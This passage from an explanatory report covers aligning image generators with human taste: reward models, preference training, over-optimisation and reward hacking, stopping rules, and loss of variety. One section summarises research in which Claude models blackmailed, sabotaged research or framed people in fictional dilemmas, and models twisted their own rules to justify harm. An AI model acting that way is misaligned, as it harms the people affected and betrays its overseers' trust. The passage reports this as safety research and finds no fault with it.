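| Judges see and use the page | 81.9 | 1.04 |

The appearance scores are weak evidence of beauty, because the same kind of screenshot judge supplied both the reward and the final score. Xiao and colleagues checked the judge against ten people on 200 pairs of pages. It agreed with them 80.9% of the time, while they agreed with one another 68.7% of the time. But the pages came from ten existing models, none of which had been trained to score well with this judge, so the check cannot show whether the judge remains reliable on pages from a model that has been.

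The interaction count is easier to trust because whether a button works is not a matter of taste. Rubrics suit requirements such as working buttons, legible text and elements that do not overlap. For other qualities, overall choices and edits have an advantage because a designer can move a title without being able to say why it looks better there.

### Talking through the reasons

People may not know their criteria until someone asks. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a system that helps people work them out in conversation:

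1. The system shows a person a few varied examples of an agent's behaviour, and the person says what is good or bad about each.
2. A language model guesses which features the person is relying on and suggests others they might consider.
3. The person responds, and can revise their earlier answers.
4. The system asks about the example it is least sure how to judge.
5. A language model reads the whole conversation and judges new behaviour accordingly. Its verdict is the reward.

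Blair and colleagues had 21 people use the system to define "respectful" behaviour for an agent picking apples among neighbouring orchards, and nine others use it to say what a self-driving car should do when every option would harm someone. They compared it with a version that collected explanations of examples but left out the guesses and suggestions. The full conversation predicted people's later judgements more accurately, with 68% accuracy against 59% for the orchards and 65% against 53% for the car.

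Part of this advantage may come from the conversation changing people's minds. Several participants revised their idea of respect after reading the system's suggestions. They judged the test cases afterwards, so their judgements could reflect ideas that only the full version had recorded. A considered view may be worth more than a first reaction, so this is not necessarily a fault. But a system that suggests criteria can also lead people towards the ones it happens to mention.

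Ordinary training on cases sometimes did better. A small neural network trained on 30 of a person's own choices reached 79% for the car, but only 59% for the orchards. The conversations used four to six examples, so they suit situations where a person will not label many cases. They used GPT-3.5, and a newer model would probably make better use of what people said.

Blair and colleagues did not study beauty, where reasons may be harder to give. Even with the car, one participant attributed some of the difficult choices to "vibes".

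### Whether reasons carry further than cases

The strongest reason to collect explanations is that they might help a system judge cases unlike any it has seen. The best evidence for this comes from research on how AI systems behave, not on their judgments of beauty.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to stop Anthropic's Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, where a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI acting properly in very similar dilemmas. The rate of misconduct in the test dilemmas fell only from 22% to 15%, but it fell to about 3% when the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values.

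However, training on cases like the test did not reduce misconduct in separate automated audits. Training on examples in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice did reduce it. About 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of these examples also worked as well on the original test as 85 million tokens of test-like cases. In another experiment, training on stories about AIs behaving well and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

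It is hard to say how much of this was due to the reasons. The advice differed from the test-like cases in its situations as well as its fuller reasoning, and variety alone may help. One comparison kept the situations the same but left out a step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit the constitution better. Misconduct was 19% without that step and about 1% with it. But the rewriting could have changed the advice itself as well as the reasons for it.

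Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they do not fully understand why some of these methods work, and that their tests cover only a limited range of situations. Their experiments also concern conduct, not beauty. Few people could write as much about why a courtyard is beautiful as a company can write about why blackmail is wrong.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to taste with an experiment on cheese preferences. The researchers first trained one copy of a small language model on documents that explained these preferences by a liking for affordable things, and another copy on documents that explained them by a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on identical statements of the preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. The first copy then preferred affordable items in art, fashion and transport, while the second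 took more pro-American positions on political questions. The cheese examples fit both explanations equally well, so the documents determined what each copy learned from them.

Reasons did not replace examples, though. Models that read the documents without training on the cheese preferences generalised less well than models that did both.

Li and colleagues also tested whether it is better to explain a rule or to add more detailed ones, this time in dilemmas about conduct. Both reduced misconduct, but explanations were better at stopping a model from twisting its own rules to justify harm. In one model, the rate of this behavior fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with more detailed rules. Someone writing a rubric might also benefit from explaining why each criterion matters before adding more.

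The same method might help the architect with her ten courtyards. If she values them for being enclosed and not for being old, a page explaining this could replace many photographs. But enclosure is easy to name. If she loves the way the walls and the light go together and can't describe it any further, she will have to keep choosing between courtyards or correcting the ones the system designs.

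## Training a generator against the reward model

A reward model only scores pictures, so developers need a way to use those scores to get better pictures. The simplest method, best-of-*n* sampling, leaves the generator unchanged. The generator makes, for example, 100 pictures, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Training instead changes the generator so that it makes high-scoring pictures more often. Both methods favor whatever the reward model scores highly, including pictures it scores highly by mistake.

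### The objective

Training usually tries to maximise this quantity:

average reward − β × KL divergence from the reference generator

The reference generator is normally a frozen copy from before this stage of training. KL divergence measures how far the new generator has moved from it. For each picture the new generator makes, we divide the new generator's probability of making that picture by the reference generator's, then take the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms, and it is zero if nothing has changed. The second term of the objective is the KL penalty, and β sets its strength.

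Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the exact solution:

new probability = old probability × exp(reward / β) / *Z*

*Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the old generator responds to a request with a plain picture 90% of the time and a fine one 10% of the time, and the reward model gives them 0 and 2. The best new generator then depends on β:

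| β | Share of fine pictures |
|---|---|
| 2 | 23% |
| 1 | 45% |
| 0.5 | 86% |
| 0.25 | 99.7% |

The penalty keeps the generator close to the kind of pictures that annotators judged, where the reward model is most likely to be right. But the penalty does not depend on whether a score is correct, so if the picture that scored 2 were malformed, its share would still grow by the same amount.

### Learning from a group of pictures

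The formula describes the best generator but does not show how to reach it. Policy-gradient methods get there by trial and error, and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a common choice for images. An image generator starts from random noise and turns it into a picture in a series of small steps, but the reward model scores only the finished picture. GRPO works like this:

1. The generator makes several pictures for the same request.
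2. The reward model scores them.
3. Each picture gets an advantage, which is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. Training makes the steps that led to above-average pictures more likely and the others less likely, with a limit on how much one update can change.

If four pictures score 5, 6, 6 and 7, their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, so the two that score 6 give the generator no training signal.

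Many current generators use flow matching, in which the starting noise fully determines the picture, so there are no alternative steps to encourage or discourage. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) solved this by adding randomness to each step. It also cut the number of steps from 40 to 10 during training to save time. The method raised the accuracy of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 63% to 95% on GenEval, a test of whether a picture has the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. Accuracy at writing requested text rose from 59% to 92%. A program can check both, so the results show that the training method works but are weak evidence of whether it can teach beauty.

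### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the separate reward model. Their solution links each reward to a change in probability, so it also works backwards. If a generator has become more likely to produce a picture than the reference is, it behaves as if that picture had a high reward. They substitute this implied reward into the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives the loss for one comparison:

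loss = −ln(1 / (1 + exp(−β × (*w* − *l*))))

Here *w* is the logarithm of the new probability of the winning picture divided by its old probability, and *l* is the same for the losing picture. *Z* cancels out because both pictures answer the same request. If β is 1 and the generator has become twice as likely to make the winner and half as likely to make the loser, the formula gives the winner an 80% chance of being preferred. Training pushes hardest on the pairs where the formula currently favors the loser.

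Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, is simpler to run than reinforcement learning because it trains on a fixed set of comparisons and doesn't need to generate new pictures. But the loss depends only on the gap between *w* and *l*. A generator that becomes half as likely to make the winner and one eighth as likely to make the loser gets the same loss as the generator above. When Lee and colleagues trained Krea 2, both pictures in a pair became less likely, at different rates, and the model drifted until fine-grained visual flaws appeared. They added a term to the loss to reduce the drift.

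Over-optimisation also happens without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that language models trained with DPO and similar methods improve and then get worse as they move away from the reference model.

### Why the best-scoring picture disappoints

Suppose a picture's score is its true quality plus an error. The two are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest-scoring of 100 pictures then has an expected score of about 3.5 but an expected true quality of only about 1.8. The other half of the expected score is error, because choosing the highest score favours pictures with large positive errors as much as it favours good pictures.

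In this case a wider search still helps, but the outcome changes if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are much more common. The last column of the table uses such errors, drawn from Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, with the same standard deviation as before.

| Pictures searched | Expected score, normal errors | True quality, normal errors | True quality, heavy-tailed errors |
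|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 0.06 |

For example, a picture can score 6 because its quality and error are both 3, or because its quality is average and its error is 6. With normal errors, the first case is about 8,000 times as likely, because a single extreme value is so rare. With the heavy-tailed errors, the second case is more likely. A wider search is more likely to find an average picture that the reward model has badly overrated.

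Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general versions of both results. If quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty can raise true quality without limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some generators get enormous average reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference, yet are no better than it. They produce a hugely overrated output slightly more often than the reference does, which raises the average reward a lot but adds very little KL divergence.

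The second theorem shows that such generators exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues also examined two reward models for text and found that their scores looked mostly light-tailed. But they point out that real errors are probably not independent of quality.

A reward model with a low error rate on test pictures can still be a poor training target, because the test pictures come from the generator before training, and training moves the generator towards the rare pictures that score highest. Suppose a reward model ranks pictures perfectly, except that it gives its highest scores to one malformed picture in every thousand. It would order 99.8% of random pairs correctly, and a check of 100 random pictures would miss the fault about 90% of the time. But the best-scoring of 100 pictures would be malformed about 10% of the time, the best of 1,000 about 63%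 of the time, and the best of 5,000 about 99% of the time.

### Measuring the rise and fall

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of over-optimisation. Asking people about every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model for text instead. The gold model labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model to raise its scores from the smaller models and tracked its gold score.

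The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the smaller model's score kept climbing. Gao and colleagues fitted simple curves to it, where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence and *a* and *b* depend on the reward model:

- best-of-*n* sampling: gain = *d* × (*a* − *b* × *d*)
- reinforcement learning: gain = *d* × (*a* − *b* × ln *d*)

The first curve peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The curve, derived from searches of up to 1,000 answers, correctly predicted the results of searches of up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models barely beat chance.

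Independent, normally distributed errors would have slowed the improvement without reversing it, as the table of searches shows, so the fall means that the reward models made some worse kind of error. The exact curves may not carry over to pictures, and the gold model was only a stand-in for people.

Gao and colleagues did not find a clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their mathematical model, the best achievable gain grows roughly as:

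√(the smaller of ln *M* and *K*)

*M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence allowed. The tests of the dependence on *M* used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again with a large reward model for text in place of people. The square root of ln *M* fitted the peaks very well, though ln *M* itself did almost as well in most tests.

Taken literally, the rule implies that 500 times as many comparisons raises the achievable gain by only about 40%, and that *K* should grow in step with ln *M*. For best-of-*n* sampling, *K* is roughly ln *n* − 1, so a developer who doubles the number of comparisons can search about twice as many pictures. The rule does not give the right starting value of *K*, which depends on how well comparisons made for one request apply to other requests.

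### Bright colours and malformed rackets

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) show what over-optimisation looks like in pictures. They trained the image generator Janus-Pro against several rewards, one at a time, for about 3,000 steps. One was HPS, a predecessor of HPSv3 that predicts which pictures people prefer. Another used an object detector to check for the requested objects, and a third used an AI model to judge whether the picture matched the request.

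Training against HPS led to vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colours, and the pictures matched the requests less well. The run began to collapse after about 1,200 steps. The object detector and the matching judge led to plain scenes with the object in the middle. Combining HPS with the object detector made training steadier, but the colours were still oversaturated.

All the runs produced malformed objects, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures, each with one well-formed picture and one with visible flaws, and checked which picture each reward model scored higher. They counted a tie as half right.

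| Reward model | Sound picture higher | Tie | Flawed picture higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward (Hong and colleagues' own) | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

The LAION predictor gave the picture without flaws the higher score only 42% of the time. This is unlikely to be chance, so flawed pictures may tend to have some other feature that raises their scores, such as richer colour. The predictor was trained mostly on contest photographs, which don't show faults like six-fingered hands, so it had little opportunity to learn about them. A generator trained on its scores would not be rewarded for drawing hands properly.

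ArtifactReward scores a picture by the probability that a general AI model answers "no" when asked whether the picture contains unrealistic flaws. Hong and colleagues needed only about 200 example pictures to make it, because they adjusted the wording of the question automatically and left the model unchanged. They then added it to each of the other rewards and trained again. GPT-4o rated the results for realism and aesthetic quality.

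| Training reward | Realism | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|
| **Smaller generator** | | |
| None | 0.355 | 0.379 |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.612 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.576 | 0.547 |
| Object detector | 0.410 | 0.440 |
| Object detector and ArtifactReward | 0.555 | 0.507 |
| **Larger generator** | | |
| None | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.661 | 0.582 |

Adding ArtifactReward to HPS made the pictures more realistic but lowered their aesthetic marks. Hong and colleagues attribute the drop to less exaggerated colour, which would mean the pictures did not really get worse aesthetically. This explanation fits the object-detector runs, where the colours had not been exaggerated and the aesthetic marks went up. But ArtifactReward might also penalise deliberate departures from realism. Its optimised question includes an instruction to disregard artistic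 styles, but this may not always work. GPT-4o may also favour strong colour, so people would have to compare the two sets of pictures to settle the matter.

Training the larger generator on HPS alone raised its aesthetic score by 0.10 but made its pictures less realistic than they were before training. This is the clearest example of why the aesthetic score isn't enough to judge whether training succeeded.

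### A reward model that falls behind

A reward model learns from pictures made before the generator's training begins, but the generator's pictures change during training. *HPSv3++* (2026) measured the effect on HPSv3, which became less able to tell better pictures from worse ones as training went on. The pictures for each request grew more alike, and the standard deviation of HPSv3's scores within a group fell from 1.07 to 0.82.

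GRPO makes this worse because it divides by that standard deviation. A scoring error of half a point produces an advantage of 0.47 when the standard deviation is 1.07 and 0.61 when it is 0.82. The generator therefore responds more strongly to the same error late in training.

HPSv3++ updates HPSv3 with 212,000 new comparisons, each between two pictures that a newer generator, Qwen-Image, made for the same request. This suits GRPO, whereas many older datasets compare pictures from different generators, which are easier to tell apart. The new model also takes into account how capable the generator is and how far training has gone.

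The spread of the reward model's scores grew from 1.23 to 2.67 during training, but this is weak evidence because the model was trained to spread its scores out. The table shows better evidence from actual use, the results of using each reward model to train the generator FLUX.1-dev. Neither the LAION aesthetic score nor GenEval was part of the reward.

| Training step | LAION score, HPSv3 | GenEval, HPSv3 | LAION score, HPSv3++ | GenEval, HPSv3++ |
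|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.00 | 0.870 | 6.00 | 0.870 |
| 200 | 6.16 | 0.893 | 6.23 | 0.887 |
| 400 | 6.32 | 0.870 | 6.32 | 0.908 |
| 500 | 6.51 | 0.825 | 6.41 | 0.903 |

When the generator was trained against HPSv3, its aesthetic score kept rising after it had started to get objects, colours and positions wrong. With HPSv3++, this decline in accuracy started later and was much smaller.

People also preferred pictures from the generator trained with HPSv3++. Twelve annotators compared two copies of Qwen-Image on 100 requests, one trained with HPSv3 and the other with HPSv3++, and chose the HPSv3++ copy 77.5% of the time. HPSv3++ had an advantage in this comparison because it had learned from Qwen-Image's own pictures. The training settings were also aggressive, and the paper acknowledges that gentler settings make the visible difference smaller. Some of the preference may therefore come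 from HPSv3 failing under settings that a careful developer would not use.

### Whether the KL penalty is enough

Gao and colleagues found that a stronger KL penalty, a natural fix to try when a reward model goes wrong far from its training data, made no measurable difference to the gold score at a given distance from the reference. It only made the generator stop sooner, as early stopping would, although they warned that this could depend on their settings.

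Liu and colleagues disagree. In their image experiments, a generator trained with the penalty took longer to reach the same high reward as one trained without it, but it kept its image quality. *dFlowGRPO* (2026) supports them. Two of its generators reached 0.93 on GenEval, and the one trained with the penalty scored higher on most other measures.

In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) examined the pictures themselves and reached a conclusion closer to that of Gao and colleagues. The penalty slowed training, but generators trained with and without it showed similar faults once they had reached similar rewards.

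Part of this disagreement may come from what each group measured. Liu and colleagues and *dFlowGRPO* relied on automatic quality scores, which can miss the faults that Liang and colleagues saw. The type of reward may also matter. A generator can count objects correctly and still paint a rich scene, so the penalty can protect the scene without lowering the reward. When the reward is a flawed measure of beauty, high scores may come from the flaws, and a penalty on distance cannot distinguish those gains from real improvements in beauty. A fair test of a penalty compares generators at equal reward, because at equal training time the penalised one has changed less.

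Adding a second reward can help where the penalty does not. When Liang and colleagues trained with GenEval as the only reward, backgrounds disappeared from the images. Adding HPS brought them back because it gives empty scenes lower scores. The faults still returned with enough training, so Liang and colleagues also recommend early stopping.

### Krea 2's pipeline

Krea 2 combines most of these methods. After general training on a very large collection of images, Lee and colleagues moved the model towards good pictures in stages:

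1. **Curated examples.** The team chose a small set of highly aesthetic images by hand, trained separate copies of the model on different visual domains, and merged the copies. This reduced the excess colour saturation and texture problems of earlier versions. Once there were enough images, their quality mattered far more than their number.
2. **Artificial comparisons.** The model trained on a large set of automatically generated pairs, using the team's variant of DPO. Most pairs included at least one picture made by the model itself.
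3. **Human comparisons.** A second round used only the choices of Krea's in-house annotators.
4. **Reinforcement learning.** A method similar to GRPO trained the model on four rewards at once, covering general aesthetics, following the request, rendering text, and avoiding malformed structures.

This order makes sense because the examples bring the model close to the desired style before any reward model is involved, so reinforcement learning has less to change. The human comparisons come late, when they can correct faults that the nearly finished model still has.

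For the aesthetic reward, the team tried a Bradley–Terry model that scores one picture at a time and an AI judge that compares two. They chose the Bradley–Terry model because it gave a better balance of quality and speed when scoring huge numbers of pictures. The reward for following the request uses a rubric specific to each request, which confines the subjective part of the training to the aesthetic reward.

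The fourth reward was added because the model, when rewarded only for aesthetics and following the request, learned to make pictures that looked plausible at first glance but had extra fingers, malformed limbs or distorted text. General-purpose AI judges often missed these faults. Hong and colleagues found the same problem in a different generator, which suggests that it comes from the rewards more than from any one model.

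During reinforcement learning, the team also dropped, or used less often, requests whose pictures were all equally good or equally bad. The advantages for these requests are close to zero, so the model learns almost nothing from them. The system that expands users' short requests needed a separate reward for variety.

The report gives no figures for what each stage contributed. It is good evidence that experienced developers found all four rewards useful, but it doesn't show that another team would need the same ones.

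### Warning signs and stopping rules

The main warning sign is a training reward that keeps rising while an independent measure falls. The independent measure has to differ enough from the reward that the two fail in different ways. In Hong and colleagues' runs, training on HPS also raised the LAION aesthetic score, while scores on the tests of objects and matching fell. A developer who checked HPS only against the LAION score would have seen nothing wrong.

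Some signs are visible in the pictures. *NormGuard* (2026) mentions over-sharpening, colour bias and unnatural lighting. Liang and colleagues add recurring styles, colours and layouts, and backgrounds that become simpler or vanish. The reward model's worst overestimates collect among the highest-scoring pictures, so it helps to look at those as well as a random sample. Two other signs appear in the training records: the scores within each group bunch together or, with DPO, both the preferred and the rejected pictures become less likely.

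A developer also needs to decide in advance when to stop training. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes stopping after the score on an independent evaluation has fallen twice in a row, then going back to the best saved version. In simulations, this rule caught 99% of the runs that were over-optimising and wrongly stopped only 1.5% of healthy ones. Stopping after one fall risked reacting to noise, and waiting for four meant the rule hardly ever applied. But the simulated training curves were designed to peak and then decline, so the percentages are weak evidence about real runs. The result about timing is more useful. Evaluating after every 5% of training saved 24% of the planned computing, while evaluating after every 30% saved less than 1%.

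Other rules act on the reward or use an automatic detector:

- *LeapAlign* (2026) stops pushing a picture's score up once it passes a set threshold, which removes the incentive to chase extreme scores.
- *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used a detector of over-optimisation to decide when to stop training a language model. The result beat a model trained with a KL penalty, according to GPT-4.

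For beauty, the independent evaluation should come from people, because every automatic measure is another proxy. At each check, annotators could compare pictures that the current version and the original generator made for the same requests, without knowing which is which. With 200 independent comparisons, the share preferring the current version has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. A drop from 60% to 57% could easily be noise, but two drops in a row, ending below 50%, would be a good reason to stop training.

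After stopping training, a developer can collect comparisons of the generator's latest output, as in the backflip experiment, retrain the reward model on them, and resume training from the generator's best saved version.

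## Keeping variety in what is produced

A generator can score well on every picture it makes and still have learned little about beauty. If ten requests for a beautiful picture produce ten mountain lakes at sunset, each may be lovely, but the generator has left out austere paintings, wet grey streets and every other form of beauty. A reward model usually scores one picture at a time, so a picture of a lake gets the same score however many similar ones the generator has already made.

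Training can narrow a generator's output even if the reward model is accurate. Suppose a generator makes photographs half of the time and watercolours the other half, and people choose the photograph in 55% of comparisons. By the Bradley–Terry formula, photographs should score ln(55/45) = 0.20 higher. Training on those correct scores, with a KL penalty of strength β, leads to these shares:

| β | Photographs | Watercolours |
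|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.05 | 98% | 2% |

When the penalty is weak, a style such as watercolour that wins 45% of comparisons almost disappears. The few watercolours that remain may still be excellent, so this loss of variety differs from the blandness that comes from averaging tastes.

### A slight preference for the familiar

The same thing can happen between styles of equal quality. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces it partly to "typicality bias", annotators' tendency to favour familiar text. The paper cites psychological research showing that people tend to like things more when they have seen them before, and that text that is easy to take in seems truer and better. Training then amplifies this preference until the model gives only a few kinds of answer, which researchers call mode collapse.

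To measure how typical an answer is, they use the probability that a language model gave it before any feedback training. The reward then has two parts:

reward = true quality + α × ln(old probability)

Here α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the solution to the training objective gives:

new probability = old probability × exp((true quality + α × ln(old probability)) / β) / *Z*

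The bias term can be simplified, because exp((α/β) × ln(old probability)) is the old probability raised to the power α/β. So:

new probability = (old probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality / β) / *Z*

If all the answers are equally good, the quality term is the same for each and does not affect their shares. The trained distribution is then the original one raised to the power 1 + α/β and rescaled to add up to 1. Any bias towards the familiar makes this power greater than 1, which shifts probability from rare answers to common ones.

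Suppose a generator makes pictures in two equally good styles, 60% in one and 40% in the other, and α is four times β. Each share is then raised to the power of 5 and rescaled so that they total 100%. Since 0.6⁵ is 0.078 and 0.4⁵ is 0.010, the shares become about 88% and 12%. A rare style shrinks much more. If three equally good styles start at 50%, 40% and 10%, the third ends up in about one picture in 4,000.

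Doubling β would lower the power from 5 to 3 and change the 88–12 split to 77–23. But it would also weaken the effect of true quality, so the generator would improve less.

The evidence for a bias toward typical answers comes from HelpSteer, a collection of AI answers that people rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. *Verbalized Sampling* compares 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request that were rated equally correct. The estimate of α, the strength of the bias, was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which of two language models measured typicality. An answer one standard deviation more typical than the other would be rated more helpful about 59% of the time.

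Two correct answers can still differ in quality, and the more typical one may be clearer. The strength of the effect is also uncertain, because the researchers measured typicality as an average per token, while the derivation uses the probability of the whole answer. For answers of 100 tokens, the measured α would have to be divided by 100 before being used in the formula. If β were 0.1, the power would then be about 1.06, which barely changes a 60–40 split. The data therefore support a bias towards the familiar, but they don't show that it is strong enough to cause most of the narrowing. The data are also about helpful text, so they may not apply to beautiful pictures.

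### How alike the answers are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how much language models repeat themselves and one another. They collected 50 answers from every model to each of 100 real requests with many good answers, such as a request for a metaphor about time. They report results for 25 models in detail. They used software to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculate how similar the lists were, with 1 meaning identical.

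When one model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity between its answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were almost as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from Alibaba produced the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself". Using several models may therefore add less variety than a user would expect.

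These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar good, varied answers would be. Jiang and colleagues give a reference range of 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers, but most of those pairs answer different requests. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of all pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. So the models do repeat themselves, but much of the similarity comes from answering the same request.

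Counting ideas directly gives a clearer picture of variety. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time and found that 80.5% of the 750 answers used a river. The figure was 90.2% in 2,150 answers that Jiang and colleagues had collected. But time drew some of the least varied answers among the 12 subjects that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

Nobody has established whether people would give more varied answers than AI models do. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, and a group of people might choose it nearly as often. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this in a small trial, but suspected that AI had written most of the "human" answers they received. Answers would at least differ from one group of people to another, whereas millions of users may consult the same model.

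Jiang and colleagues do not settle why models resemble one another, since learning from similar text could also explain it. *Verbalized Sampling* gives more direct evidence about feedback. It reports that variety fell during post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on general text.

Reward models may add to the problem by scoring equally good answers differently. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 answers, and found that reward models' scores followed the average human rating less closely among answers of similar quality. Part of that drop is unavoidable, because any judge will match human ratings less well when the answers differ little in quality. But a generator trained on the scores will still favour whichever answer the reward model scores highest.

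### Asking for several answers

The easiest remedy is to change the request. Zhang and colleagues ask a model for five jokes about coffee along with the probability of each, a method they call verbalized sampling. A collapsed model gives its most typical response to any request, so it repeats one particular joke when asked for a joke. When it is asked for five, its most typical response is a varied list. They argue that also asking for probabilities can bring back the spread of answers the model had before feedback training. Their proof shows only that this is possible, because it assumes the model can state those probabilities accurately.

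The table compares three ways of asking. The software scores run from 0 to 100, and people rated pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| | One at a time | A list | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Variety, measured by software** | | | |
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| **Variety, rated by people** | | | |
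| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Most of the gain for jokes came from asking for a list. The probabilities mattered more for poems and stories, at least to human readers. Quality scores from an AI judge fell by one to three points, about as much as they did with a plain list. Asking for answers below a set probability, such as 1%, increased variety further. More capable models gained more from the method.

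The advantage of asking for probabilities over asking for a plain list may not hold for other tasks. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested simple questions with many possible answers. GPT-4o, giving at most 100 answers, covered 92.8% of the possibilities when asked for a plain list and 87.2% when also asked for probabilities. A smaller model did slightly better with probabilities.

Rewording a request also increases variety, though by less than some measures suggest. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose, the answers became more varied by several software measures. Among answers that could be classified, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. More answers were also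 too unusual to classify, so the count may have missed some new ideas.

### Rewarding variety during training

Developers can also protect variety while they train a model. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that training a model to imitate examples can leave it with too little variety or too much, depending on the model and the data, but can also correct either fault. For training on comparisons, *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that keep good but rare answers in the data, and others that reward novelty as well as usefulness.

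Krea 2 uses a prompt expander, a language model that turns a short request such as "a cat on a chair" into a detailed description for the image generator. Its developers trained the expander partly on how well the resulting pictures scored. Expanders trained this way can learn a single style that reliably earns a high reward, for example by adding the same soft window light to every picture of a cat.

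Lee and colleagues therefore gave the expander another reward for producing different pictures from the same request. The vision model DINOv3 turned each picture into a list of numbers, and the reward was higher when the lists in a group differed more. Lee and colleagues tried reducing this reward's weight as training went on, but the pictures quickly grew more alike once the weight became too small. They concluded that the reward had to stay active throughout training.

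Krea gives no figures, but the result makes sense. The other rewards keep pushing the expander towards its highest-scoring style, and variety learned early in training does nothing to prevent this later. Random changes would also earn a reward for difference, though Krea's other rewards limit this by favouring pictures that are good and still match the request. A vision model may still score a new background as a large difference and fail to detect a change of mood that a painter would notice.

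Variety also depends on the generator's training data, because a reward for variety cannot easily produce a style that the data never contained. Before the later stages of training, Lee and colleagues grouped their images by content and sampled from the groups so that rare subjects stayed in the data.

### Should a generator share people's taste?

Helliwell (2024) argues in *Aesthetic Value and the AI Alignment Problem* that full agreement with human values is undesirable in aesthetics. This challenges the assumption, made so far in this report, that a generator should make what people find beautiful, in all its forms. The argument supports what the philosopher Martin Peterson calls moderate value alignment, the view that AI should share some human values but not necessarily all of them all of the time.

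Helliwell argues in an interview, AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *The Art of Misalignment*, that people are unreliable judges of what they will come to value. Van Gogh's paintings gained recognition only later, and an AI that always supplied exactly what people wanted would leave no room for work like his. An AI might also create new kinds of aesthetic value, such as the "weirdness" of AI pictures with extra fingers or misplaced features, which some artists pursue because a human would not fail in that way. Helliwell still wants AI to share human values where art has ethical consequences.

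Krea trained its model not to produce extra fingers. This suits most users, but a few artists valued the extra fingers, so a developer who penalises malformed hands is making a choice about taste as well as correcting an error.

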